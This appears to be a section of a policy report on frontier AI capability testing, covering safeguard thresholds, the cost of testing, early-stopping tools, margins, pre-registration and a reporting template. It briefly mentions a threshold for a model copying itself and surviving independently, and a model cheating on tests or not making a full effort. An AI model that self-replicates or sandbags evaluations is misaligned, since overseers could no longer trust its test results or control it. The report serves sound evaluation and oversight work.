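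In February 2026, Anthropic described this position as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

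If a test has become too easy for a model to fail, developers can use a harder one. One way to make a test harder is to use newer material, as OpenAI did after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a sequence of increasingly demanding tests. Developers first compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe. If the new model is stronger, they test it for the particular skills that attackers need but lack. If it has those too, they can simulate much of an attack with human participants or add safeguards as a precaution. Because a simulation can take months, developers can add the safeguards without waiting for it.

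### Acting before the verdict

Anthropic took that precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it hadn't determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the protections for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it.

The company could act quickly because, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, it had started preparing the protections while its previous model didn't yet need them. They included programs that screened requests and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model, so a thief would need longer to copy it. Anthropic reported only a moderate increase in computing costs and kept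 the option of removing the protections if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

The cost rule supports this decision even if a crossing is fairly unlikely, because the safeguards were narrow and affordable. It gives less support to a far more expensive precaution. According to a RAND report cited by Anthropic, the highest of RAND's five security levels is "currently not possible". If a policy required that level whenever a developer was in doubt, the developer would have to stop or break the policy.

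Version 3.4 of the policy has no equivalent of the "sufficiently far below" rule. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for known chemical and biological weapons, and to state in its risk reports whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold. If a model crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay it until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If some competitors will soon have one, and all of them have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures, with delays if necessary.

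OpenAI's written framework ties safeguards to reaching a level, so its early precautions for Astra went beyond what the framework requires. OpenAI reports that the largest training run it had held back resumed on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Google's alert levels have a similar purpose. For misuse, though, Google requires safeguards on use to be judged adequate before outside release, but not before internal use or further development.

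### Where more testing pays

Testing is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. Even a perfect test is worth no more than the expected cost of the mistake it prevents:

maximum value = the smaller of p × C_miss and (1 − p) × C_false

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million and a miss costs $400 million. A perfect test is worth up to $19 million when p is 5%, but only $400,000 when p is 0.1% and $1 million when p is 95%. The value is highest at the bar, where the developer is least sure what to do. Real tests are imperfect and worth less, but the $27,000 prompt search described earlier could still be a bargain.

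The total-effect indices for the verdict show which factors to test. If two factors interact, the evaluator may have to study them together, as with the prompt and the token budget in the three-factor test. If research showed that attackers had only the small budget, the model would never cross the threshold and the evaluator would not need to test more prompts. If they had the large one, the verdict would depend on the prompt, so the evaluator should test that next.

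The closer a model's score is to the pass mark, the more tasks a test needs. With a pass mark of 50%, a simple 95% confidence interval excludes the mark after about 20 tasks if the model scores 30%, 263 if it scores 44%, and 9,600 if it scores 49%. In the last case, applying the safeguards is probably cheaper than finding out whether the model needs them.

Evaluators rarely know the score beforehand, so they can save money by deciding during the test when to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch presents optstop, a free AISI tool for making that decision. It estimates the uncertainty in a model's success rate on each task and across groups of tasks. According to AISI, it stops sampling when the uncertainty range is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise continues to the end of the planned budget. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because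 the purpose of the test may be to find one rare success. Ruling out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row, assuming independent attempts.

In trials on public benchmarks in areas including mathematics, science and writing, optstop skipped 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. Tests with few planned runs offer smaller savings. AISI suggests trying the tool first on a completed test, then having it report what it would have skipped in a live one, and only then letting it stop runs. The tool logs every decision to stop, so others can check the savings.

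For a capability threshold, evaluators need to know whether the score is above or below the pass mark, and a precise or stable score may not settle that. A range of 47% to 52% may be narrow enough for a ranking, but it leaves the verdict open if the pass mark is 50%. Evaluators should therefore add the pass mark to the stopping rule, and keep testing while the range includes it and the budget lasts. Inspect, AISI's testing software, supports custom stopping rules, and AISI's *Early Stopping* suggests concentrating runs on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. Evaluators need to choose the rule beforehand, because someone who checks an ordinary 95% interval after every task and stops at the first convenient result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

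### Do wide margins backfire?

A wide margin triggers safeguards early, and a developer that finds them too expensive may change the threshold instead. Williams and Freund give some evidence for this worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old one discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. They prefer openness about this to a commitment that nobody would keep, but fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

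Developers sometimes loosen a threshold to correct it, rather than to reduce the burden of meeting it. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. It had concluded that the ability, at the level first defined, didn't call for stronger safeguards. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such a correction from a retreat, so a developer that changes a threshold should publish its verdict under both the old and new wording.

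Narrow margins have a worse effect, because they can reward weak testing. Suppose a developer declares a crossing only if the whole 95% interval is above a pass mark of 50%. A model with a true score of 55% would trigger the declaration 89% of the time in a test of 1,000 tasks, but only 17% of the time in a test of 100, so the developer can improve its chance of avoiding safeguards by testing less. If it must instead show that the whole interval is below the pass mark, better testing helps it, because a model with a true score of 45% would be cleared 89% of the time with 1,000 tasks but only 17% of the time with 100.

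The margin should therefore be wide when the evidence is weak and narrow as the evidence improves. The least burdensome safeguards should come first, with more burdensome ones added only at a higher probability. This order also reduces the temptation to rewrite the threshold.

### Fixing the plan in advance

After seeing the score, a developer could choose a margin narrow enough to avoid safeguards, or a critic could choose one wide enough to demand them. Pre-registration, which means filing the analysis plan with an outside party before testing, makes both harder. The plan should fix the ranges, the rule for combining tests, the treatment of refusals and cheating, the cost ratio and the stopping rule.

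Anthropic's experience is a reason not to specify too much in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced its predefined tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

That is a good argument against freezing the list of tasks, but not against freezing the rules for interpreting them. A developer can add a better test in the final week and still follow its plan for handling refusals. If it has to depart from the plan, it can publish the verdict with and without the change. Honest amendments are possible. Hong and colleagues lowered a pass mark in their biology trial before they knew which group anyone had been in. But pre-registration doesn't fix a bad plan, so before testing starts,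 the outside party should be able to object to ranges that are too narrow.

### A one-page reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for the made-up three-factor test. The probabilities and the cost ratio are also invented.

| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold and baseline verdict | Pass mark of 60; score of 40 with the developer's set-up; not crossed |
| Factors and ranges | Prompt: standard or improved. Grader: strict or lenient. Token budget: small or large |
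| Spread of results | Scores from 40 to 72; two of eight combinations cross |
| Indices for the verdict (first-order, total effect) | Prompt 33%, 67%; grader 0%, 0%; budget 33%, 67% |
| Combinations that flip the verdict | Improved prompt with large budget, under either grader |
| Probability of a crossing, with reasons | 45%: a 90% chance that attackers have the large budget and, independently, a 50% chance that they find the improved prompt |
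| Cost ratio and who set it | 20 to 1, set by the regulator; act above 4.8% |
| Final verdict and decision | Cannot rule out; apply the safeguards |
| Next test | In four months, or sooner after a major change in tools or training |
| Not varied | Scaffold, choice of tasks, attempts per task, whether the model made a full effort |
| Plan and departures from it | Lodged with an outside reviewer before the first run; no departures |
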